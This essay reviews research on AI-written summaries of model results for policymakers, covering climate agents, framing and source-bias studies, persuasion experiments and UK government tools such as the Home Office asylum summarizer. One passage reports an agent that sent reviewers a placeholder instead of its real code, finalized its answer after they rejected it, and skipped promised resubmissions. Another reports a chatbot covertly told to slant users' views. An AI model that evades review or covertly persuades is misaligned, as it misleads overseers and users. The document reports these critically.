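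Sometimes the agent makes the important choice before it writes anything. For a projection of global temperature, it first excluded models that respond very strongly to carbon dioxide, because they tend to overestimate recent warming. This is defensible, but it also removes some of the highest projections. The agent then chose five of the remaining ten models, supposedly the ones that best matched past temperatures, but one of the five ranked seventh. A reader who saw only that the selected models pass 2°C in 2054 under the middle scenario would not know about either choice.

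CMIP-Forge has other language models review the agent's work, but this process is unreliable. In the rainfall case, the agent had done the actual calculation earlier in the session but sent the reviewers a placeholder instead of its real code. Both reviewers rejected it, and the agent wrote its final answer anyway. In four other cases, the agent acknowledged that a reviewer wanted changes but never resubmitted the corrected code. The reviewers were also sometimes wrong, and the agent could change correct code to satisfy them. A note that "two independent AI reviewers examined this analysis" would therefore give an official too much confidence in it.

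The choice of language model also affects emphasis. In *Transforming climate services with LLMs and multi-source data integration*, Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues asked their system, ClimSight, about the risks and benefits of climate change for growing wheat near Marrakech. They ran it twice on nearly identical data, with a different OpenAI model writing the answer each time. GPT-4o focused on heat, lack of rain and floods, and listed stronger winds as a possible benefit. The slower and more expensive o1-preview added pests and soil degradation, left out the wind, and recommended specific measures such as drip irrigation.

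Both answers give August temperatures to a hundredth of a degree, such as 36.77°C for the 2040s. Even if these figures match the model output exactly, they can be of little use to someone deciding whether to plant wheat. Neither answer gives an uncertainty range or names the emissions scenario behind the projections, and August is a poor month to emphasize because Moroccan farmers normally harvest wheat by early summer.

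Kuznetsov and colleagues consider o1-preview suitable for final decisions and GPT-4o for a first impression. Their evaluation was too weak to support that advice, because it used only 30 test questions and a language model did the scoring.

In *EarthLink* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), five climate scientists rated an AI agent's plans, code and charts on 36 tasks and found the output practically useful in 16. The agent's plans were better than its code, and its charts were the weakest part. Guo and colleagues warn of "plausibly wrong" results, where code runs without an error message but computes something slightly different from what the user asked for. The system also wrote short accounts of what the projections might mean for harvests and public health. These came from the language model's general knowledge, not from models of farming or disease, and the developers call them illustrative.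 A reader who saw these accounts alongside the projections could easily think that model runs supported both.

*Constrained LLM Reporting for Geospatial Climate Risk* (2026) tested a much narrower task, in which language models wrote a report from a small table of risk scores for a dam. The reports on climate hazards contained no invented numbers, and adding an expert's example report to the prompt made the text more reliable for the more complicated scores. Narrowing the task seems to help, although a single dam is weak evidence. The share of claims rated as supported also depended on which language model did the judging, which is another reason to be cautious about EpiNarrate's scores.

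None of these climate tests measured coverage against a list of what a decision-maker needed. We know that the systems can omit a range or a scenario, but not how often they do.

### Different summaries for different readers

A summary that suits one reader may be useless to another. *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations* (Giabbanelli and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a model used to design a hospital. Administrators want to know how the layout affects staffing, doctors want to know how it affects delays, patients want to know how to find their way around, and public health officials want to know whether it would work in an emergency. A single summary for all of them would be either very long or unsatisfactory to most.

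Giabbanelli and Agrawal propose interviewing each group of readers about what it needs, generating several versions of a summary and revising them in response to readers' reactions. Developers could adjust a summary's length, style and topics, and how much of the important content it covers. They report no trial results for this plan, and at the time they knew of no study that had tested which parts of a simulation to explain to which audience.

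Tailoring a summary to the reader's role makes sense if it is based on the decision the reader has to make. In the three-option epidemic example, a hospital manager needs the upper bound on deaths more than the cost to the Treasury, while a finance minister needs both. Tailoring to the reader's preferences is riskier. Many readers dislike caveats, so a system that learns from their reactions could gradually remove the uncertainty ranges and get better ratings for it. Giabbanelli and Agrawal cite research suggesting that when a simplified model leaves gaps, people may fill them with what they would like to be true.

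Giving ministers different briefs could help a cabinet notice a slant, but ministers may argue without realizing that their numbers come from different scenarios. Starting every brief with the same few results and assumptions would make this less likely, and the rest could still address each minister's own concerns.

### More model runs to choose from

Until recently, the time it took to run a large model limited how many results anyone could select from. An emulator, a fast program trained on a slower model's past results to imitate it, loosens that limit.

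*ML-IAM v1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator for the models that link the economy, energy use and emissions. Some well-known models of this kind take three minutes to eight hours to run a single scenario. The emulator produced up to 866 scenarios in 14 to 85 seconds. On scenarios it had not trained on, its results accounted for 97% to 98.5% of the variation in the original models' results.

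This could be an improvement for ministers, because an official could ask what happens if solar power costs more than expected and get an answer before the meeting ends. But the emulator predicts only energy use by source and emissions of three greenhouse gases. It takes economic growth as an input, so it can't show what a climate policy would do to growth. It also reproduces what existing models would calculate, including any mistakes they share. Shin and colleagues therefore present it as a complement to the original models.

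AI agents are also starting to build models. In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), twelve agent systems each tried to build a simple model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, from 35 years of observations. The best models rivalled one that scientists had published. An office with such tools could soon choose among models as easily as it chooses among scenarios.

The more results an office has to choose from, the more it can slant a brief. In the earlier example, the three of 20 results that most favoured a closure scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1. With 866 results, the top three would typically all score above 0.99, even though the average would still be 0.5. Every number in the brief could be correct and traceable to its source, so a minister would learn more by asking how many scenarios the office ran and whether it chose the three before or after seeing the results.

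## Experiments on AI advice and its readers

An official with a table of model results may ask an AI system what the results mean and what to do about them. The official has to describe the results in words, and the wording can change the AI's advice. That advice can then change what a minister decides. Researchers have tested these two effects separately, mostly with invented dilemmas and members of the public.

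### Same odds, different advice

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built FrameBench-HPS, a test with 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. Each scenario comes with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings (success, failure and neutral). Seven language models answered the resulting 2,880 questions with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", a risk score from 1 to 5 and a short explanation.

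In one scenario, the user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance of no positive outcome. Neither mentions how much the user could gain or lose, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer, and a cautious adviser could also defend "no". But answering "uncertain" to the first version and "no" to the second would be inconsistent, because both contain the same information.

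That was the most common kind of change across the whole test. Zhang and colleagues grouped each language model's answers by scenario and probability, which gave 6,644 complete groups. The recommendation differed between the success and failure wordings in 2,153 groups (32.4%), but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%).

| Answer to success wording | Answer to failure wording | Groups |
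|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| Any other change | | 171 |

The first two rows make up 92% of the changes, and in both the failure wording led to less favourable advice. Full reversals were rare, but that is only partly reassuring, because a minister may drop a proposal that gets a "no" from an adviser and keep considering one the adviser calls uncertain.

The difference also showed in the prose. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They thought the answers to the failure wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and guided the user more directly.

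GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of groups, while the other six language models did so in 22% to 33%. The wording affected the risk scores most when success was unlikely, with an average gap of 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and 0.11 at 80%. An official would therefore need to take more care when asking about a policy that is unlikely to succeed, such as a travel ban meant to keep a virus out completely.

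Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these changes could be random. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and put each question to three of the language models three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, and answers to different wordings in 34.3%, so most of the effect is due to the wording rather than chance.

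### Putting both probabilities in the question

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. Without either remedy, the language model's recommendation changed in 34.2% of pairs. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the user's phrasing reduced this to 22.8%. Rewriting the question in a standard form, with the chances of success and failure in one sentence, reduced it to 6.7%.

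The second result follows almost automatically from the method. In the startup example, both versions turn into the same sentence, which gives a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of none. The language model then gets the same question twice, and any remaining disagreement between its answers is about as large as random variation would produce. The experiment shows that a standard form works, but not that the language models became less sensitive to wording or that their advice improved. The standard sentence also puts success first, and Zhang and colleagues did not report what happens if failure comes first.

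Stating the chance of both outcomes is still a useful remedy, because an office can do it without changing the AI system. An official could always give both figures, as in "a 60% chance that hospitals stay within capacity and a 40% chance that they don't." This works only if the result comes with a probability, which scenario projections often lack.

Some sensitivity to wording may be reasonable. A person who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be worried about losing money, and a good adviser would take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may reasonably vary when a question leaves out the user's preferences. But an official who copies a line from a table has not expressed a preference, and an AI system can't tell whether the wording reflects one.

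### Whether more information helps

The startup question is very short, and an official would normally supply more background. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether extra information makes wording matter less. The language models chose between a safe option and a gamble in four emergencies, including an outbreak threatening 600 people that closely follows the disease problem. Before choosing, each could read up to four of seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

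The table shows how many percentage points more often each one chose the safe option when the text described what would be saved instead of what would be lost.

| Language model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

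More information usually reduced the gap, but GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to wording with four cards than with none. The reductions are also hard to interpret, because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. A language model that had tended to choose the gamble might switch to the safe option because of those reasons and remain just as sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge this problem. A set of cards with equally strong reasons on each side would show whether more information actually reduces that sensitivity.

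For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain". With cards available, they chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of those runs, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The disease problem is well known, so the language models may have learned the usual human answer from their training text. Or they may react strongly to any mention of deaths. The second explanation would matter more to health ministries, whose briefs frequently mention deaths, but the results are consistent with both.

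Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. In decisions made after reading at most one card, students chose the safe option 69% of the time when the text described gains and 49% when it described losses. Every student first saw the outbreak and a reserve fund described as gains, then a storm and a wildfire described as losses. Topic, order or fatigue could therefore explain some of the difference, and the sizes of the human and AI effects are not comparable.

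All six language models answered without working through the problem first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a study by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), which found that gain and loss wording had little effect on language models that do reason first. This may not hold for advice, since GPT-5 is a reasoning model and its recommendation still changed in 33% of groups in FrameBench-HPS. Reasoning may help less with the startup question, which leaves much more to judgement than a well-defined choice between two options with the same average outcome.

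### Naming the author

Officials who ask an AI system to assess evidence will often mention where it came from. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how naming a source affects the assessment. Four language models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, including lockdowns. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, such as with no author named, or with "a person from China" or another language model as the supposed author, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

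Average agreement was generally above 90% when no author was named, whichever language model had written the statement. Agreement fell for all four models when the statement was attributed to a person from China. The fall was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points across all topics and 24 on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so the rating depended on what the author was expected to believe, not on the argument.

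For OpenAI's o3-mini, the fall on international politics was under 3 points. Germani and Spitale also used opinions, which data can't confirm or refute. An AI system comparing hospital projections from several countries has numbers to work with, so the authors' nationality may well matter less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Removing names before asking would prevent the problem, but it could also hide something a minister may want to know, such as that a company paid for a study of its own product. Staff could submit the evidence once with the names and once without, and look into any difference.

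### Summaries that change what people buy

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often AI summaries change the tone of their sources and whether the change affects readers' decisions. Six language models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 26.4% of cases.

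That figure averages very different rates. The rate ranged from 14.5% for one language model on product reviews to 45.9% for another on interviews, according to an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and Alessa and colleagues' replies to the paper's reviewers. All six models were small or already dated. Large current systems may do better, but size alone did not guarantee a lower rate. The largest open model tested, with 27 billion parameters, was among the worst.

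Some of the apparent changes in tone are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings for 92% of 500 sampled reviews. If it also mislabelled 8% of summaries, and its errors on reviews were unrelated to its errors on their summaries, up to 15% of faithful summaries would seem to have changed tone. That is about the rate measured for three of the six language models on product reviews. The true share of faithful summaries wrongly counted as changed should be lower, because the errors are probably related: reviews that are hard to classify tend to have summaries that are too.

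In about 10% of cases, the summary was also noticeably closer to the first third of its source than to the middle. For a modelling report that opens with results and has its assumptions in the middle, this would be a bad habit. (A third figure, that the language models were wrong on about 60% of questions, comes from a separate task about recent news. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly connects it to the product reviews.)

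For the experiment on readers, the researchers picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Seventy people read either these summaries or the original reviews, which covered products such as headsets and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for readers of the originals. Readers of the summaries were therefore 60% more likely to say they would buy, and they were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The "32% more likely" in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point gap between the rounded figures.

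A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, although a simple test overstates the certainty if it treats each person's several choices as independent. But the experiment measures the effect of the worst summaries, not typical ones. The researchers chose extreme changes on purpose, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* In the earlier version's figures for four language models, about 4% of product summaries had become positive. If each of those raised purchases by 31 points and the other summaries had no effect, AI summaries would raise purchases by just over one point on average.

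The average might even go the other way. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that the language models tend to lean positive, but the most common change in those figures was from positive to neutral. People who read a summary changed in that way might be less keen to buy than people who read the original review, but the experiment did not test readers of such summaries.

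The comparison also mixes the effect of the changed tone with the effect of tidier prose. AI summaries are shorter and tidier than customers' complaints, which might make people prefer a product even if the summary were faithful. Adding a group that read accurate AI summaries of the same reviews would show how much of the gap came from the changed tone.

One of the paper's reviewers asked whether human summarizers would have done better. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use language models at a scale people couldn't match, so what matters is whether the bias is acceptable. That is a fair answer for an online shop with millions of reviews, but less convincing for a minister, who needs a few briefs a day and has staff who could write them.

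Changing the summary had a large effect on which product readers chose but very little effect on the price they put on it. When two kettles are similar, a 4.5% difference in perceived value may be enough to decide the choice, just as a small influence can decide between the evenly matched programmes in the disease problem.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment with customers on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries of hotel reviews increased the share of users who made a purchase. They also led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. Customers may have been better off, because they could compare more hotels in the same time. But readers who stop opening the source lose the easiest way to notice that a summary is wrong.

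A table of model output has no tone, so an auditor would have to decide what tone suits the numbers before applying the measure used by Alessa and colleagues to a summary of the table.

### Hidden slant and open argument

The changes to the product reviews were accidental, but someone who controls an AI system could also slant its text deliberately. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that works in everyday use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who first spent four weeks getting used to it.

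For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so in passing, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

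The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues calculated that, in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would change the result by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7, so possibly not at all) and the open conversation would change it by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. If the hidden arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on the rest was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so brief remarks seem to persuade people less even when they see them.

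Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. This is reasonable for voters, who can talk to a chatbot about anything, but much less reassuring for briefs. A minister who asks for a summary of epidemic projections will certainly read about the epidemic, and a slant can run through the whole summary.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to that situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account.

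| What participants experienced | Shift in views (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Occasional hidden remarks over eight weeks | 0.034 |
| An assigned discussion, favourable instead of balanced | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The favourable version still had an effect of 0.101 three weeks later. The rows cover different topics, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a slanted text on a subject the reader has to consider can have a much larger effect than occasional remarks. I think the middle row is the best guide to the effect of a slanted brief, although a minister has advisers to argue with and the participants had only the chatbot.

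AI systems can be very persuasive when they argue openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Over 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In a test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

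The AI system's persuasive advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. A one-page brief also limits length, so an AI-written page may be no more persuasive than one by a skilled official. That would change if the minister could question the AI system afterwards, because it could then answer every doubt with new facts, which might all be true yet all favour the same option.

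### How officials treat algorithmic advice

The people in these experiments were shoppers, voters, students and other members of the public. Officials might be more careful, or they might trust a computer too much because they are busy. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) tested this in the Netherlands by asking participants to make hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert.

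In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than an expert's. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this pattern selective adherence. They did not find it when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants.

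The study does not prove that officials follow algorithms selectively. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the participants more alert. If so, their caution might fade, or might not extend to subjects without a recent scandal.

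A minister could be similarly selective with a brief, accepting a projection that supports a closure they already want and questioning one that doesn't. The climate negotiators in Paris may have done something like this when they stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the models' projections. But the Dutch participants received a score about one person. They did not have to interpret a summary, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice a missing option or assumption.

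### The trial that nobody has run

No published trial seems to have given officials AI summaries of model runs and recorded what they decided. The closest experiments each cover only part of this. FrameBench-HPS examines AI advice but includes no one who acts on it. The product study recorded the choices of people who read altered summaries, but those people were shoppers. The Dutch study included officials but did not give them summaries.

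Their results cannot be combined to fill the gap, because they measure different kinds of change. The 32.4% of groups in which wording changed the advice includes moves such as "uncertain" to "no" on an investment, while the 31-point effect comes from altered product summaries, such as a bad headset review that becomes a good one. Multiplying the two figures to get about 10 points would therefore be meaningless.

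A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a finished set of projections, such as the American ones on whom to vaccinate against COVID-19, and randomly divide officials into three groups. One would read a summary by the modellers, another an unedited AI summary, and the third an AI summary required to give the same types of results and assumptions for every option. The officials would then choose whether to recommend the vaccine to nobody, high-risk groups or everyone, estimate how many deaths each choice would avert, and say which assumptions their estimates depended on. Their answers would help show whether a summary had changed their decision by misinforming them or by drawing their attention to something else.

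The harder part is finding enough officials. A trial would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 40% to 60% in support for one option. To have the same chance of detecting a shift from 45% to 55%, which could still decide a close argument, it would need about 390 in each group, or nearly 1,200 across three groups. The Dutch study recruited more civil servants than that. No country has that many ministers, so a trial of this size would have to test the officials who brief them.

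## AI summaries in government and the checks on them

Governments have started using AI summaries without such a trial. British officials have guidance on prompting a language model to draft a ministerial submission, the paper that asks a minister for a decision. Ian Murray, a technology minister, described the guidance in a June 2026 written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). Officials must read the draft to make sure it is accurate and relevant, and must verify its sources. Murray did not mention checking for omissions. An official could follow all these instructions and still send a minister only the most convenient figure for a closure.

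Murray also didn't say how many officials draft submissions this way, or whether any of the drafts summarized a model run.

### Where officials use AI

One large, routine use of AI summaries in government is in probation. Officers used a tool called Justice Transcribe to summarize more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* The tool saved over 25,000 hours of staff time, or about ten minutes a meeting. Officers may notice if a summary leaves something out because they were at the meeting, but a minister reading a summary of an epidemic model can't check it against memory.

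There is less public information about policy work. Officials in the science department use tools such as Microsoft's Copilot across their work, according to an April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). When officials draft legislation, they most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026). This is safer than having AI write the text, because officials may never notice what an AI draft leaves out, whereas they can ignore a bad objection to their own draft.

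The Institute for Government, a think tank, has also described Redbox, a government AI tool that can summarize the recommendations in submissions. An official could therefore draft a submission with one language model, and a minister's office could shorten it with another. The losses from each step add up. If three steps each kept a random 80% of the important facts, the minister would receive about half of them.

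The submissions that ministers get now are also a poor standard. The Institute for Government's *How to improve the ministerial submissions system* (November 2026) calls the system "outdated and dysfunctional".

In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026) makes a similar criticism of policymaking as a whole. She used to lead data science at 10 Downing Street and recalls seeing, more than once, four men from the same school make policy there overnight. Her main example is a £3.7 billion probation reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry paid private companies according to how many offenders did not reoffend, but reoffending data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the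 contracts early cost £467 million.

An accurate AI summary of the ministry's forecast would have repeated the £10.4 billion figure. It could have included a warning to ministers about the payment scheme only if someone had also given the AI system probation staff's objections. AI makes it easier to include such material, and Gilbert is right that the alternative is sometimes a policy with no evidence behind it. But choosing the sources then has as much influence as choosing what the summary says.

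The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the UK government's assessments of new regulations, has published one of the few accounts of AI use in economic analysis. It found that AI can check whether an assessment follows the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to comparing costs and benefits, but not whether the assumptions are defensible. In the invented epidemic table, AI might confirm that officials had calculated the £900m cost of a full closure correctly but fail to flag that the figure left out lost schooling.

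The committee is considering training a system on its past opinions, though it accepts that this might only produce a better imitation of its house style. It is also considering letting analysts across government get AI feedback on their assessments before they submit them. Analysts could then correct mistakes sooner, but they might also learn which phrases earn good feedback and leave weak assumptions unchanged.

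Finance ministries, central banks and public health agencies seem to have published little about AI summaries of model runs. Nobody has shown that a decision-maker relied on AI-written text from PolicyEngine or EpiNarrate.

Plans for AI at the IPCC are also mainly proposals, and the four scenarios by Buck and colleagues describe possible futures. AI is attractive because the three main reports of the sixth assessment cite about 66,000 publications. It could help authors find papers and sort review comments without writing any of the summary. Even this would affect the result, because the full report would leave out any paper the search missed, and comparing the summary with the report would not reveal the omission. Drafting the summary with AI carries another risk, because people find it harder to defend sentences they didn't write. The carbon budget stayed in the summary in 2013 because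 its authors had prepared to defend each sentence.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The best-documented case is only an analogy, because it involves no quantitative model. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarize interviews with asylum seekers for the caseworkers who decide their claims. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Each contains one person's account rather than results that depend on a scenario, but caseworkers, like ministers, have limited time and read an AI summary of a long source before making a serious decision.

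The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the summary tool, and in the second, 45 did. Each pilot had a comparison group of 15. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Reviewers who sampled the decisions found similar quality in both groups.

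However, specialists had checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilots therefore did not test what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary, which is the main danger once specialists no longer check every one.

The survey evidence is also limited, because only 26 people answered the survey that the Home Office used. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. In separate interviews, no caseworker felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that summaries have no influence, because someone who has read only one version of a text can't know what they would have decided after reading another.

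All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but much of its evidence comes from Home Office replies to information requests and questions from members of parliament. The group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the results may not apply to newer systems.

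Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures don't explain the other 19. Summaries that failed or that someone flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, or 15% of the original 203. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate after both reviews is probably between about 10% and 20%.

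A summary failed if the specialists judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it 2 or less for consistency. Relevance, another of the form's five criteria, covered whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score for relevance did not fail a summary.

| | Pilots, 2024 | After the rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Failed | 9% | 22%, or 15% after a second review |
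| Missing facts | A reason for removal | Scored, but no failing mark |

Illingworth concludes that a summary cannot fail for leaving out key facts. This is slightly too strong, because a specialist might call a summary useless for that reason. But a clear and consistent summary that omits one decisive threat to the claimant could pass. The three true sentences about the epidemic table have the same problem, but here it is built into a department's marking form.

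According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the Open Rights Group called the new failure rates "significantly higher" than the pilots' 9%, but also found the procedure for failing a summary unclear. The tool may have performed worse in ordinary use, where interviews are more varied, but the different criteria make this hard to tell. The new checks judged usefulness, which could have added failures that the pilots would not have counted, but they also treated omissions more loosely, which could have hidden some.

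The group also objects that 203 is only about 0.3% of the roughly 70,000 cases it estimates the Home Office handled in those months. A random sample of that size would be enough to estimate the failure rate, since its accuracy depends much more on its size than on the share of cases it covers, but it is far too small to protect claimants. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, but if it produced one in every case and 15% were unfit, about 10,000 unfit summaries went to caseworkers. The sample may also be too small to compare failure rates between nationalities or languages, and the Open Rights Group points out that nobody has published how the pilots' errors were distributed.

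Asylum claimants may correct the transcript of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI has summarized it. Nor does it show them the summary that caseworkers see, and a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group objects to this, the Electronic Immigration Network reported. The claimant is the person most likely to notice a missing fact. For a brief on an epidemic model, that person is the modeller, who may not see the final text either.

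### Whether readers check the source

The Home Office's main safeguard is its caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Ministers also say caseworkers still read every document.

Illingworth argues that this conflicts with the claim that the tool saves time. The 23 minutes came from reviewing transcripts, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. Another possible explanation is that people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. Some users described the summary as a refresher, which fits this explanation. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages of the transcript caseworkers open and for how long. If those who get a summary skip more pages, Illingworth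 is right.

The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said the lack of references reduced the time they saved, and it also makes errors harder to find. Since the rollout, staff have had an inbox for reporting bad summaries, which received seven reports in four months. If only 1,000 summaries had gone out and 15% were unfit, there would have been 150 unfit summaries, so the low number of reports is no reason to think the tool is working well.

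Ministers would probably check AI summaries less than caseworkers do. A caseworker has the transcript and a duty to read it, while few ministers would know how to search the output of an ensemble of model runs. A rule that "a human makes the decision" protects a minister from errors in an AI summary only if someone in the office compares the summary with its source.

### One number in the wrong prices

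The British government's guidance on checking analysis grew out of mistakes in a 2012 rail competition. The Department for Transport chose a company to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, but then cancelled the competition because officials had miscalculated how much money bidders should guarantee. One error was that the department's tool gave amounts in 2010 prices and officials used them as if they already allowed for inflation. With inflation of 2.5% a year, £100m in 2010 prices becomes about £145m after 15 years, so this mistake can make a guarantee almost a third too small. Cancelling the competition cost taxpayers about £50 million.

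Leaving out the price year misleads readers in the same way as quoting a projected death toll without its scenario. A summary could reproduce the £100m figure exactly and pass a check that every number has a source, but readers would still draw the wrong conclusion without the words "in 2010 prices".

Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed the government's models after the failure, and the first edition of *The AQuA Book* followed in 2015. The book assigns commissioning, carrying out and checking an analysis to different people. A minister's aide who asks a chatbot to shorten the finished report may have none of these roles, so the shortened text can reach the minister without the checks that the model and the report went through.

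Departments could close this gap by treating the summary as part of the analysis and giving the checker the exact text the minister will read. Checking a one-page brief might take a few hours, which would be too much time for a routine update but little for a decision about a lockdown. Under the existing guidance, checks should already be in proportion to the stakes.

It is hard to say how well the guidance works, because nobody can count the mistakes it has prevented. It isn't enough by itself, because it did not stop the Treasury from altering the "toy" epidemic model in 2021.

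### Registers and published advice

The UK has a public register where government departments describe the algorithms they use. It does not list the Home Office's interview summarizer or a second Home Office tool that searches and summarizes information about asylum seekers' home countries. The Home Office told Illingworth's sources that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered their own summarizing tools.

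Public Law Project, a legal charity, has found 11 high-risk government AI systems that are missing from the register, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A researcher who finds no AI summaries of epidemic models in the register therefore can't conclude that no department uses them.

Even a complete register would reveal little about ministers' briefs. It covers only tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so an official who pastes a modelling report into a general chatbot probably doesn't have to register anything. Entries describe a tool's purpose and oversight but don't include the summaries it writes.

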